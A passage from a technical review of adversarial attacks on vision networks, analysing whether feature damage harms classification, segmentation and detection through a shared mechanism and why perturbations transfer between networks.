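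On every task in the table, a perturbation that distorted the embedding and attention together was about as harmful as the more effective of the two distortions alone. An attacker who doesn't know the task can therefore distort both, which supports the small-damage claim. The result gives less support to the common-cause claim, because the combined attack may succeed on different tasks for different reasons.

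### When damaged features don't change the decision

SAM3 is a segmentation model that takes an image and a noun phrase and outlines every matching object. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, argue that a perturbation can disturb SAM3's low-level features without changing its final decision about whether the object is there. They offer this as a reason for their attack's design, not as a measured result, but the way SAM3 reaches a decision makes it plausible.

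For each candidate object, SAM3 estimates the probability that the object matches the phrase. It also estimates the probability that anything in the image matches. It multiplies the two and keeps candidates whose product exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.5.

If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is 0.81. If damaged features lower both to 0.75, the score falls to 0.56 and the model still detects the object. If they instead leave the candidate's probability at 0.9 but lower the whole-image probability to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45, and the model discards this candidate and all the others, however good their masks are.

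Wang and colleagues tested perturbations that add one fixed pattern to every image and change no pixel by more than 8 levels. SAM3's mask AP on clean images, averaged over five datasets, was 59.4. Four older methods, which they adapted to SAM3, had almost no effect, leaving AP between 56.8 and 59.5. A fifth lowered it to 47.5 and a sixth to 21.8. Their own method, which targets the features, the final scores and the masks together, lowered it to 18.7.

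These results fit the paper's argument but don't confirm it, because the paper doesn't report how far each perturbation moved the features. The weak methods may have barely changed them. Another test in the paper points the opposite way. When parts of the paper's method were removed one at a time, the attack weakened most without the part that distorts the features.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, provide clearer evidence that the same damaged features can do different amounts of harm. Users can also point SAM3 to an object by clicking on it or drawing a box around it, and the image encoder computes its features without using either prompt. On one set of videos, the same perturbation lowered SAM3's mean IoU from 69.7 to 7.9 with clicks, a loss of 89%, but from 88.1 to 41.1 with boxes, a loss of 53%. A box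 shows where the object is and how far it extends, which probably makes up for some of the information lost from the features.

### What variation a shared mechanism allows

Differences in the amount of harm don't by themselves rule out a shared mechanism. The same dose of poison can kill a mouse and leave a horse unharmed, though it acts on both in the same way. Tasks and networks may likewise differ only in how much feature damage they can tolerate.

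The SAM3 experiments show how large such differences could be. Wang and colleagues' attack removed about 5% of the mask AP with a pixel limit of 4 levels, 68% with 8 and 90% with 16. When harm rises this steeply and one network tolerates pixel changes twice as large as another does, the same attack could remove 5% of the first network's score and 68% of the second's. The very different losses that Kashyap reported on polyps and skin lesions could have a similar cause.

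*Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) gives this reply some direct support. Within each of three backbones, the size of the feature change ranked segmentation heads by damage almost perfectly, but it did not determine which pixels the heads got wrong.

Experiments on video networks also suggest that different tasks rely on many of the same parts. In four video transformers, Yang, Liu and Nie (*Beyond Head Importance*, 2026) ranked the 384 attention heads by how much they mattered for recognizing actions. They then replaced the outputs of the top quarter with constant averages, trained a new classifier on the resulting features, and repeated the test on three other tasks. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

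| Network | Actions | Objects | Direction of motion | Success of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 34.3 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| VideoMAE | 25.7 | 51.6 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 23.9 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

The size of the loss varied a good deal, but all four tasks suffered in every network. Yang and colleagues trained a new classifier each time, so the losses can't come merely from an old classifier receiving unfamiliar inputs. By contrast, removing the lowest-ranked quarter of the attention heads mostly did little harm, and in many cases accuracy rose. When they ranked the heads separately for objects and for actions, 34 to 57 of the top 96 for objects were also in the top 96 for actions, compared with 24 expected by chance.

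Some patterns of variation would be incompatible with a single cause, though. Suppose that a disruption *d* changes some property of the features by an amount *m*(*d*), and that the loss on each task *t* depends only on this amount:

loss on task *t* = *g*ₜ(*m*(*d*))

Each task can have its own curve *g*ₜ, steep or shallow, as long as more change never means less harm. If disruption A hurts classification more than disruption B does, A must have the larger *m*, so it must hurt segmentation, and every other task, at least as much as B does. A *crossing*, where A is worse for classification but B is worse for segmentation, would rule out this kind of shared mechanism.

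The extreme case is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*). Neuroscientists treat this pattern as the best evidence that two functions rely on separate mechanisms.

Kashyap's main results can't contain a crossing because they compare networks and datasets under a single disruption. Silva and colleagues found a crossing between classification and captioning, but on different backbones. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) give a more systematic example in *Putting Registers to Work*. They used 11 rules to choose which of a transformer's patch tokens to remove, removed them at one layer at a time, and measured the effect on segmentation and detection.

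Across the 11 rules, those that were less harmful for segmentation tended to be more harmful for detection, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between the two tasks. The rule that kept tokens spread evenly over the image was the least harmful for segmentation, with an average loss of 2.5 points, but the most harmful for detection, with a loss of 3.4. The rule that removed tokens closely resembling others was the most harmful for segmentation, at 8.8 points, and the least harmful for detection, at 0.8.

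A single cause can't produce this pattern, but the two tasks didn't use identical backbones. Cao and colleagues started from the same pretrained weights, then trained a separate copy for each task, with different image sizes and heads. They note that their results compare complete systems and don't isolate the effect of the task.

Which attack does more harm can depend on the task. The example that is hardest to explain away comes from Pulfer and colleagues, who ran two attacks on one frozen backbone, one designed for classification and one for segmentation. Each attack harmed its own task more than the other attack did, and the segmentation attack failed to change the predicted class in three of six example pictures. If more feature change always means at least as much harm, no single measure of that change can predict that each attack does more harm on its own task.

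Defenders could answer that both attacks used knowledge of a head, and limit the common-cause claim to perturbations chosen without that knowledge. The same experiment gives this narrower claim some support. Among the three perturbations that Pulfer and colleagues computed from features alone, the one from the patch tokens did the most harm on both tasks and the one from the class token did the least. But three perturbations are few, and Silva and colleagues' reversal, which involves two attacks that use no head, would count against the narrower claim if it held up on a single backbone.

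Finding no crossing would not prove a shared mechanism either, because the experimenter may have damaged the wrong components. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of the tasks by removing parts of the network. In one type of network, removing individual units scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, while removing particular combinations of unit activity scored 0.47. The two tasks relied on separate computations spread over the same units. Similarly, an attention head in the video transformers that matters for both actions and objects could be computing something different for each.

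## Which property of a feature change does the harm

If the mechanism is shared across tasks, some property of the feature change must predict the loss on each one. The obvious candidates are the size of the change, its direction, and the information it destroys. These are easy to confuse, but they can vary independently. A large change can be harmless, and a change that destroys no information can reduce a network's accuracy to chance.

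### What a linear head responds to

The simplest head is linear. ResNet-50's classifier, for example, averages the last feature maps over the whole image, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of them. Write the features as a list *z* and the weights for "dog" as a list *w*, the *readout* for that class. The score is *w*·*z* + *b*, where *b* is a constant and the inner product *w*·*z* multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. If damage turns *z* into *z* + *δ*, the score changes by

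*w*·(*z* + *δ*) − *w*·*z* = *w*·*δ* = |*w*| |*δ*| cos *θ*

Here |*w*| and |*δ*| are the lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), and *θ* is the angle between them. The size of the change limits how far the score can move, and the angle determines how much of that possible movement happens.

Suppose a feature has 2,048 dimensions, the readout has length 1 and the change has length 10. If the change points the same way as the readout, the score moves by 10. If it points in a random direction, the root mean square movement is 10/√2,048, or about 0.22. This is because the squared cosines between the change and 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, and a random change is equally likely to point in any direction, so its average squared cosine with the readout is 1/2,048. A random change would need a length of about 450 to move the score as far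 as the aligned one.

In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a random change has more chances to line up with a readout. If the readouts point in unrelated directions, the largest of the 1,000 movements will typically be about 0.7, still much less than 10. This may be one reason, along with the redundancy of most networks, why 100,000 random sign flips often did so little harm.

Now let two tasks read the same 2,048 features, each through one readout of length 1, with the readouts at right angles to each other:

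| Change of length 10 | Movement in task A | Movement in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Along A's readout | 10 | 0 |
| Along B's readout | 0 | 10 |
| Halfway between the two | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Random direction | about 0.22 | about 0.22 |

The changes in the first two rows are the same size, but each affects only one task. Pulfer and colleagues' classification and segmentation attacks produced this kind of pattern, which size alone can't explain. Real tasks probably lie between the case in these rows and a shared readout. If the cosine between the readouts is 0.6, a change along A's readout moves B's score by 6.

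The third row shows that one change can affect both tasks, but it moves each readout less than a change aimed at that readout alone. If *k* readouts are at right angles to one another, a change of length 10 can move them all equally by at most 10/√*k* each. That is 3.2 for ten readouts, 1 for a hundred, and 0.22 for 2,048, which is no better than a random change. A small change can therefore do serious harm to many tasks only if their heads rely on similar directions.

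The angle *θ* depends on the head as well as on the change, so it can't be measured from the backbone alone, which is a problem for the common-cause claim. Size might still predict losses well among disruptions of one kind, if they all form similar angles with the readouts. That could be why the size of the change ranked segmentation heads so accurately in *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*.

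### Where the linear picture stops holding

Even with a linear head, accuracy can drop suddenly as a feature change grows, because the answer changes only when another class gets the highest score. If the correct class, "dog", leads "cat" by 3 points, a change that cuts the lead by 2 leaves the answer correct, but one that cuts it by 4 makes it wrong.

The heads of detectors have several layers, and their sensitivity to each feature shifts as the features move. For small changes, the loss is roughly

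*L*(*z* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*z*) + *g*·*δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

where the gradient *g* gives the slope of the loss along each feature and the matrix *H* gives its curvature. The slope term behaves just like the linear head. For random changes it averages zero and is typically |*g*||*δ*|/√2,048. The curvature term behaves differently, because it grows with the square of the length and does not average out. Its mean is ½*h*|*δ*|², where *h* is the average curvature over all directions.

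Suppose that *g* has length 1 and *h* is 0.01. A random change of length 1 then moves the loss by about 0.022 through the slope and 0.005 through the curvature. At length 10, the figures are 0.22 and 0.5. The curvature effect is now larger, so the change raises the loss even though its direction is random. Direction should therefore matter most for small changes, while large ones can do harm in almost any direction. This approximation fails for still larger changes.

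The formula also applies most directly to the last features before the head. Damage to earlier features passes through more layers before reaching the head, and those layers may change both its size and its direction.

### Shaped and random distortions of the same size

If direction matters, some large feature changes should barely affect a network's output. In *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such changes in classifiers, detectors and instance segmenters. They borrowed the idea from research on human vision, where the just noticeable difference is the point at which people begin to see a distortion.

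For each task, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network, FeatJND, that takes an image's features and produces a distortion to add to them. Training rewarded large distortions and penalized changes in the head's output, while the backbone and head stayed fixed. They then compared these distortions with Gaussian noise of the same relative size, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the original features.

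Zhao and colleagues tested six classifiers and six versions of Mask R-CNN, with both convolutional and transformer backbones. On every task and backbone, the networks scored higher with the shaped distortions than with random noise of equal size. Most of the networks kept nearly all their performance until the distortion was scaled beyond the strength set by FeatJND.

Arithmetic partly guarantees the classification result. At the usual input size, ResNet-50's last feature maps contain 2,048 × 7 × 7, or 100,352 numbers, but the head uses only each channel's average, or 2,048 numbers. A distortion that adds 5 to a feature at one position and subtracts 5 at another cancels out in the average, and FeatJND could have learned to exploit this. Mask R-CNN's heads process the features region by region through several layers, so the results for detection and instance segmentation are better evidence.

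Enlarging every feature by half is another harmless distortion. The change has a relative size of 0.5, but the features still point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. Ignoring its constant terms, a linear classifier would multiply all its scores by 1.5 and give the same answer. When Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy against cosine similarity instead of size, the curves for shaped and random distortions nearly coincided over most of the range in the stronger classifiers. They think cosine similarity is too coarse a measure, since accuracy hardly changes over most of that range. Another possible explanation is that FeatJND partly rescales the features instead of turning them.

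In a practical test, Zhao and colleagues rounded the features to save storage. They used FeatJND to estimate which positions in the feature map could tolerate coarse rounding. As a control, they randomly shuffled the same rounding steps among the positions. The table gives results at the highest noise level they tried for each task.

| Task | Backbone | Score, steps placed by FeatJND | Score, steps shuffled |
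|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | Swin-B | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| Detection, AP | Swin-T | 33.7 | 13.9 |
| Detection, AP | PVTv2-b3 | 45.4 | 25.6 |
| Instance segmentation, AP | Swin-T | 29.3 | 12.9 |
| Instance segmentation, AP | PVTv2-b3 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

These gaps are large, although the detectors differed by only 3 to 9 points at the lowest noise level. Shuffling is also a better control than Gaussian noise because it changes only where the distortion is.

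However, the two versions may not have had equal amounts of distortion. Zhao and colleagues matched them with a standard formula that estimates the average squared error as Δ²/12 for a rounding step of Δ. The formula overestimates the error when the step is much larger than the feature. With a step of 4, a feature of 0.5 rounds to 0, so the error is 0.5, but the formula gives a typical error of 1.15. FeatJND's placement rule divides the tolerated distortion by the size of the feature, which tends to put the largest steps where features are small. Shuffling moves those steps to larger features, where they can cause larger errors. Some of FeatJND's advantage may therefore come from less actual distortion.

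The Gaussian comparison doesn't have this problem, because there Zhao and colleagues measured the distortion itself. Together, their experiments are good evidence that size alone doesn't determine the harm. They provide much less evidence about whether tasks share sensitive directions, because each task had its own FeatJND. Applying a distortion made for the segmenter to a classifier on the same backbone would test this. Zhao and colleagues leave a predictor that works across tasks to future research.

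### Feature directions that bring back lost objects

Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, studied the direction of feature changes by asking which changes help a detector. Pham added noise to photographs of road scenes and trained two versions of the detector YOLO11s on them. One learned only from the noisy photographs, while the other also learned to imitate the features a detector computed from the clean originals. The imitating version had a higher overall AP (0.208 against 0.184) but missed 976 objects that the other version found.

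For each of these lost objects, Pham took the simpler detector's features near the object and removed the part that pointed along the clean-image features. Two separately trained networks can store similar information in different channels, so Pham rotated what remained, without changing its length, to fit the imitating detector's features. Adding the result to the imitating detector's features brought back 129 objects, or 13.2%. Random changes of equal length in the same places brought back 42, or 4.3%.

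The random control rules out the size of the change as the explanation, but the result is not very surprising, because Pham chose objects that the simpler detector had found and then added that detector's own features, which presumably contained evidence of the object. Adding features from a different object of the same class would show how specific the useful direction is.

The experiment also found almost no difference in harm between the two changes. Of the 7,115 objects that both versions had detected, the structured change lost 33 and the random change lost 37, about half a percent each. The direction of the change affected whether missed objects were recovered, but had no noticeable effect on whether detected objects were lost. Neither change was designed to cause harm, so this doesn't contradict the results of adversarial attacks.

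Pham then tried to predict from its direction how strongly a change would affect the detector. The method first collects the gradients *g* of the detection loss at many object positions and scales each to length 1. Averaging the products *gg*ᵀ gives a matrix *C*, which records the directions to which the detector is repeatedly sensitive. The score for a change *d* among *D* features is

*q*(*d*) = *D* × (*d*ᵀ*Cd*) / |*d*|²

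Dividing by |*d*|² removes the effect of the change's size. If the detector were equally sensitive in every direction, *q* would always be 1. This layer has 256 features at each position, so if all the detector's gradients lay along a single direction, *q* would be 256 for a change in that direction and 0 for a change at right angles to it.

Pham fixed *C* before measuring any responses, then made small changes to the features of photographs not used to compute it. After controlling for the size of the feature change, the rank correlation between *q* and the size of the change in loss was 0.24 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.36). It was 0.18 on a new set of photographs and 0.23 in a different detector, RT-DETR-L. The correlation between the size of the feature change and the response was about 0.006.

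Direction was thus a better predictor than size, but a weak one. Size may still matter despite its near-zero correlation. Pham compared changes made at one fixed strength, so their lengths may not have varied enough to reveal an effect. Each change also covered the centres of all the objects in a photograph, so its total length partly reflected how many objects there were.

Direction mattered less for larger steps, as the curvature argument suggests. When Pham made the changes 16 times as large, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.08. The score also failed for another kind of change, the difference between the clean-image features and the imitating detector's features, where the correlation was only 0.02. This is a serious limitation for a general theory, because the matrix came from the detector's own gradients and still worked for only one of the two families of changes Pham tried. The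 matrix also predicts only the size of the change in loss, not whether the loss will rise or fall.

### Reconstructing a photograph from attacked features

Neither the size nor the direction of a feature change shows whether it has destroyed information. *FDA* (Feature Disruptive Attack) was an early attempt to address this for altered images. It uses reconstructions and measurements to support its claim that ordinary attacks leave useful features.

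At each position in a layer, the method compares the clean image's feature values with their average across channels. It treats the values above the average as support for the current answer. The attack then alters the image to make those features small and the other features large, by increasing

log |features that were below average| − log |features that were above average|

summed over the layers, where the bars again mean length. Suppose four features at one position have the values (4, 3, 1, 0), with an average of 2. The first two have a length of 5 and the last two a length of 1, so the expression equals log(1/5), or −1.6. If the attack could turn the values into (1, 0, 4, 3), the expression would rise to +1.6. The list as a whole would be exactly as long as before.

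To see what remained in the features, the researchers used *feature inversion*, which searches for an image whose features match a given set. After an ordinary attack, the image reconstructed from a late layer of Inception-v3 closely resembled the one reconstructed from clean features. After FDA, the original content was unrecognizable. In VGG-16, content also disappeared mainly from the later layers.

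The measurements partly agree with the pictures. Just before ResNet-152's classifier, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between clean and attacked features was 0.81 for FDA and between 0.37 and 0.60 for three label-based attacks. The difference was small in Inception-v3, with 0.55 for FDA and 0.51 for the strongest alternative.

The clearest contrast between label-based attacks and FDA came from an image captioner. The perturbations came from an Inception-v3 classifier, and the captioner used a fine-tuned copy of that network. With pixel changes limited to 8 levels, label-based attacks lowered the CIDEr score from 103.2 to between 47 and 49, while FDA lowered it to 4.9. Captions for images of pure noise scored 2.8. Evidently, the features that misled the classifier still held much information the captioner could use, while FDA left almost none.

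Failing to read information from the features in this way doesn't prove that the information is gone, although succeeding does prove that it survived. The same is true of the reconstructions. The attacked photograph has exactly the attacked features and still looks like the original to a person. So a recognizable picture that matches the features perfectly does exist, but the inversion found a different picture. At most, the result suggests that quite different pictures produce similar features.

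The reconstructions may also depend on the network. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed images after an ordinary label-based attack on two networks. With the robustly trained network, shapes and other visual elements stayed largely intact even though the network's answer was wrong. With the normally trained network, a fire engine's colour and shape changed so much that it was no longer recognisable. This weakens the claim that ordinary attacks leave the content of the features alone.

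One of FDA's own results suggests that some information about the original class survives the attack. The paper reports how far the original label fell in the classifier's ranking of 1,000 classes. If the attack had erased all evidence of that class, its average rank should be about 500. It was 380 in ResNet-152 and 669, well below the middle, in Inception-v3. A network can push the right class down so consistently only if its features still depend on that class, and a new head could in principle exploit that dependence.

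### Networks with reordered features

Disrupting features reversibly is the cleanest way to tell whether information has been lost or only made unreadable. Researchers trying to protect models from theft have in effect done this by training a network with a secret key that scrambles one of its feature maps, so that anyone who copies the network without the key gets poor results.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, scrambled a feature map in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They divided the map into blocks of 2 by 2 positions, listed all the values in each block, and reordered each list according to a key. With 64 channels, each list has 256 values. The scrambling loses no information, because each value moves to exactly one new place and can be moved back. It also leaves the length of the feature list unchanged.

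FDA's example also fits this description, since (1, 0, 4, 3) is a reordering of (4, 3, 1, 0). A readout with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 6 for the original order and −6 for the new one. FDA's objective would score this as severe disruption, but a head with its weights reordered to match would still give 6, so the objective doesn't measure information loss.

AprilPyone and Kiya trained five networks, each with the scrambling at a different depth. With the right key, the networks were 94.8% to 95.4% accurate, close to an unprotected network's 95.5%. With wrong keys, accuracy fell to between 9.6% and 11.4%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The layers before the scrambling compute the same features with any key, so only the order in which the later layers receive them changes.

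When AprilPyone and Kiya left out the scrambling in the network where it came last, accuracy was only 1.3%. A network with no information about the class would score about 10%, so this one must have had that information but mapped it to wrong answers. They also searched for a better order by swapping pairs of values and keeping the swaps that didn't reduce accuracy. In the same network, this raised accuracy from 11.4% to 89.3% without changing any weights. For scrambling in the three earliest places, the search reached only 16% to 24%.

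Segmentation fails in the same way. In *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps*, Ito, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) reordered only the channels, using the same order at every position, and tested the effect on everyday photographs. When they did this near the end of the head, FCN had a mean IoU of 58.5 with the key and DeepLabv3 had 65.2, close to their unprotected scores of 58.9 and 65.8. Without the key, both networks scored 3.49 and labelled everything in the example pictures as background.

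*Access Control with Encrypted Feature Maps for Object Detection Models* (Nagamori, Ito and colleagues, 2022) reports that detectors perform almost normally with the key and worse without it. *Access Control of Object Detection Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps* (2022) bases its method on Ito and colleagues' reordering of channels.

These results show that networks can fail at classification and semantic segmentation even when the feature change destroys no information, and the same is probably true of detection. The results don't support the small-damage claim, because reordering is a drastic change. In the four-number example, the change has a length of 6, which is greater than the features' own length of 5.1.

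A later convolution can cancel a reordering by putting its own weights in the matching order. In Ito and colleagues' experiments, training apparently achieved this at the last two of the six places they tried. At three earlier places, skip connections ran both before and after the scrambled map, and DeepLabv3 scored only 39 to 55 even with the correct key. Ito and colleagues attribute these low scores to the skip connections, which add features in one order to features in another. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepLabv3 also scored only 55 at the first place, where they expected a convolution to cancel the reordering easily.

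### What a new head could recover

Retraining the head on damaged features would show how much readable information is left in them. The experimenter keeps the damaged backbone fixed, trains a fresh head on its output, and compares the new score with the old one. For a linear head, some kinds of damage are fully repairable. Suppose that the damaged features are

*z*′ = *Az* + *c*

where *A* is a reversible mixing of the features, such as a reordering or a rotation, and *c* is the same shift for every image. A new head with the weights (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* and the constant *b* − *w*·*A*⁻¹*c* gives exactly the original scores. If the damage is only a shift, changing the constant is enough. If *A* sets some features to zero, no new head can bring them back, although it may find the same information in others.

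AprilPyone and Kiya came close to this test when they retrained their scrambled networks on a small number of images. With 1,000 images, accuracy rose to 69.4% in the network with the earliest scrambling and to 94.6% in the one with the latest. Ito and colleagues raised mean IoU from 3.49 to 41.7 in FCN and 46.2 in DeepLabv3 by retraining on a tenth of the training photographs. Both pairs of results show that recovery can be quick when the original features are still there, but they don't isolate the head's role, because the retraining apparently also changed the backbone.

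Others have retrained only the last layer, but not after an attack of this kind. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) uses the test on networks made by averaging the weights of several copies, each trained on different data. It trains a new linear layer on the frozen features and compares it with the network's own classifier. If the new layer succeeds where the old one fails, the features still contain the class information. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that the features survive but no longer match the classifier.

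Even an undamaged network can fail to use some of the information in its features. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) found that retraining the linear classifier of adversarially trained networks improved accuracy on ordinary images but reduced robustness by a larger amount.

In other cases a new classifier doesn't help. The damaged video transformers in *Beyond Head Importance* lost much of their accuracy even with newly trained classifiers. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) examined networks trained on images altered to make them useless for training. For some kinds of alteration, retraining the last layer worked no better than training one on random features. An untrained ResNet-18 with a newly trained last layer reached 40% accuracy, so a partial recovery after damage may show very little without this baseline for comparison.

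A failed recovery would be harder to interpret than a successful one, because a linear head might miss information that a larger head could extract. For altered photographs, the experimenter would also need to train and test the new head on attacked images, and to compute the perturbations without using that head, since otherwise the attack would exploit its weaknesses. If the attack uses labels, the perturbation may itself reveal the label, and the new head could learn to recognize the attack instead of the dog.

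Neither FDA nor the sign-flip experiments include a retrained head. The sign-flipped Mask R-CNN would be the easiest model to test with one, since the flipped weight stays the same for every photograph. If a new head, trained with the flipped weight still in place, recovered most of the original box AP of 0.38, the flip would have put the features into a form that the old head couldn't use. If the new head did no better than one trained on an untrained backbone, the flip would have removed most of what a head of that kind can use.

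## Why an image made against one network can harm another

If a classifier and a segmenter share a backbone, an altered image gives both of them the same damaged features, so we would expect both to fail. The same perturbation often harms networks with different weights too, but the reason is not obvious, because those networks compute different features. The common-cause claim depends on that reason, since a cause common to all networks must be something that separately trained networks share.

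Researchers have proposed that networks trained on similar pictures learn similar features, and also that networks pack many concepts into too few dimensions and end up with the same weak directions. Both could be true, but they lead to different predictions about when a perturbation will transfer.

### How well perturbations transfer

Published transfer rates are hard to compare because studies use different settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks and ran them under the same conditions. Most of its tests computed perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 photographs, changing no pixel by more than 16 levels, and counted how many of the altered photographs each classifier misclassified.

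| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic label-based attack | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| Best feature-level attack | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 52.7% |
| Best attack overall | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

The basic attack almost always fools ResNet-50 but hardly affects ViT, a vision transformer. The best attack fools both. It combines directions computed on many transformed copies of the image, which presumably makes the result depend less on the quirks of ResNet-50. Networks therefore seem to share some directions in which they are vulnerable, but the steepest direction in any one network may be mostly specific to that network.

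These figures count any wrong answer as a success. A perturbation that makes one network mislabel an image as "cat" usually doesn't make another do the same, as it should if the two had the same weak directions. One attack produced the chosen wrong label every time on ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. The most successful attack of this kind reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. Different networks can thus make the same mistake on the same altered image, but most perturbations that transfer seem only to prevent the right answer.

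Wang and colleagues also found flaws in how researchers measure transfer. Some newer attacks did worse than an older one under equal conditions, which suggests that their inventors had compared them with weak alternatives. A popular software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two studies of the same architecture may have attacked different networks. Many studies never save the altered images as ordinary image files, which would round the pixel values and could weaken the perturbation. Some attacks also use far more computation than the ones they are compared with.

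The review's own success rate has a weakness too, because it counts every misclassified photograph, apparently including those the network would have got wrong anyway. One target, a network trained to resist attacks, misclassified about 40% of the photographs under nearly all the weaker attacks. Most of those errors would probably have occurred without the perturbations.

### Similar features in the middle layers

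Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), argued that features in a network's middle layers are shared across architectures, datasets and tasks. They compared pictures of what the filters in several convolutional networks respond to, and found much the same progression from edges to textures to objects that Zeiler and Fergus had found. Late features were too specific to the network and task for a perturbation to carry over. Early features were similar across networks, but disturbing them required larger changes to the pixels.

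To test the idea, Nakka and Salzmann trained a *generator*, a separate network that turns a photograph into a perturbation. They trained it to move the features in one middle layer of a fixed classifier as far as possible without changing any pixel by more than 10 levels. They used each of five ImageNet classifiers in turn as the source and tested the perturbations on the other four. On average, the perturbations changed the label of 86.8% of the images, compared with 76.5% and 73.5% for two earlier kinds of generator trained on the classifier's output. This is good evidence that, at least for generators, disturbing middle features transfers better to other networks than pushing a classifier towards a wrong answer.

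However, similarity between networks can't fully explain the results for individual pairs, because similarity is the same in both directions and the results are not. Perturbations made on Inception-v3 changed VGG-16's answer 98.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-16 changed Inception-v3's only 46.6% of the time. This is partly because some targets are weaker. VGG-16 failed on at least 96% of the images whichever source was used. The source also matters, but not consistently. VGG-16 was the worst of the five sources in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments, but the best in Lu and colleagues' experiments with detectors and segmenters.

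Nakka and Salzmann also trained generators on other kinds of pictures. With VGG-16 as the source, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs fooled the other four classifiers 72% of the time on average. One trained on paintings did equally well, and one trained on comics did better, at 82%, but for one trained on chest X-rays the rate was only 48%. The generator's training pictures therefore don't have to be photographs, although it helps if they resemble photographs. All five classifiers were trained on ImageNet, however, so these figures can't show whether networks trained on quite different pictures have the same weaknesses.

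Similar features are probably not enough for a slight perturbation made on one network to harm another. Pulfer and colleagues fully fine-tuned a backbone and found that perturbations made on the original did little harm to the new version, even though it presumably kept many of the original's features.

The review's results don't clearly favour the middle layers either. Wang and colleagues state that, for attacks aiming at a chosen wrong label, changing intermediate features consistently transfers better than changing the final scores. But of the three attacks they count as feature-level, only one had a high average success rate, at 37.7%. The other two had 13.3% and 11.6%, below the 14.8% and 14.5% of two attacks on the final scores. When any wrong label counted, several feature-level attacks did about as well as the plain attack with momentum, and the best attack overall was not a feature-level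 one. Aiming at middle features therefore doesn't reliably make a perturbation transfer, though those features may well be similar across networks.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

"Similar features" is also a vague condition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a more exact one. *Superposition* means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It gives each concept a direction, and because there isn't room for all the directions to be at right angles, changing the evidence for one concept also changes the scores of others. (Stevinson and colleagues call these concepts "features", a word that elsewhere means the numbers a layer computes.)

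Suppose that a layer has only two numbers in which to store evidence for "dog", "cat" and "truck". The directions are

- dog: (1, 0)
- cat: (0, 1)
- truck: (−0.6, 0.8)

The layer multiplies each concept's direction by the amount of evidence for that concept and adds up the results. The score for a concept is the inner product of this sum with the concept's own direction. If an image contains 1 unit of dog evidence, 0.8 of cat and none of truck, the sum is (1, 0.8). The scores are 1 for dog, 0.8 for cat and 0.04 for truck, so the answer is "dog".

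Adding 0.2 units of truck evidence changes the layer's values to (0.88, 0.96) and the answer to "cat", although the image still contains more dog than cat and hardly any truck. The table shows what the same change does to two other networks. One has a third dimension, so all its directions are at right angles. The other has two dimensions but stores "truck" in the opposite direction, (0.6, −0.8).

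| Network, after adding 0.2 units of truck | Dog | Cat | Truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.24 | Cat |
| Three dimensions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Dog |
| Two dimensions, "truck" reversed | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.16 | Dog |

In the network with "truck" reversed, the perturbation makes the right answer more secure. The error depends on how the directions are arranged, not on crowding alone. If the three directions were spaced evenly at 120 degrees, truck evidence would lower the dog and cat scores by the same amount, so this change wouldn't cause the error.

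Stevinson and colleagues derive the most effective small change for a linear network like this one. To turn class *j* into class *k*, the perturbation *δ* should be proportional to

*W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)

where *W* is the matrix that turns the inputs into the layer's numbers and the *w*s are the readouts of the two classes. In the first network, turning "dog" into "cat" calls for changes in the ratio −1 for dog, +1 for cat and +1.4 for truck. The most useful evidence to change is therefore evidence about trucks.

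The formula depends only on inner products. If another network has a rotated version of the same arrangement, its stored numbers all differ but its inner products are the same, so the same perturbation is best for both. This would explain how a perturbation can transfer between networks whose feature values look quite different.

### Testing the superposition account

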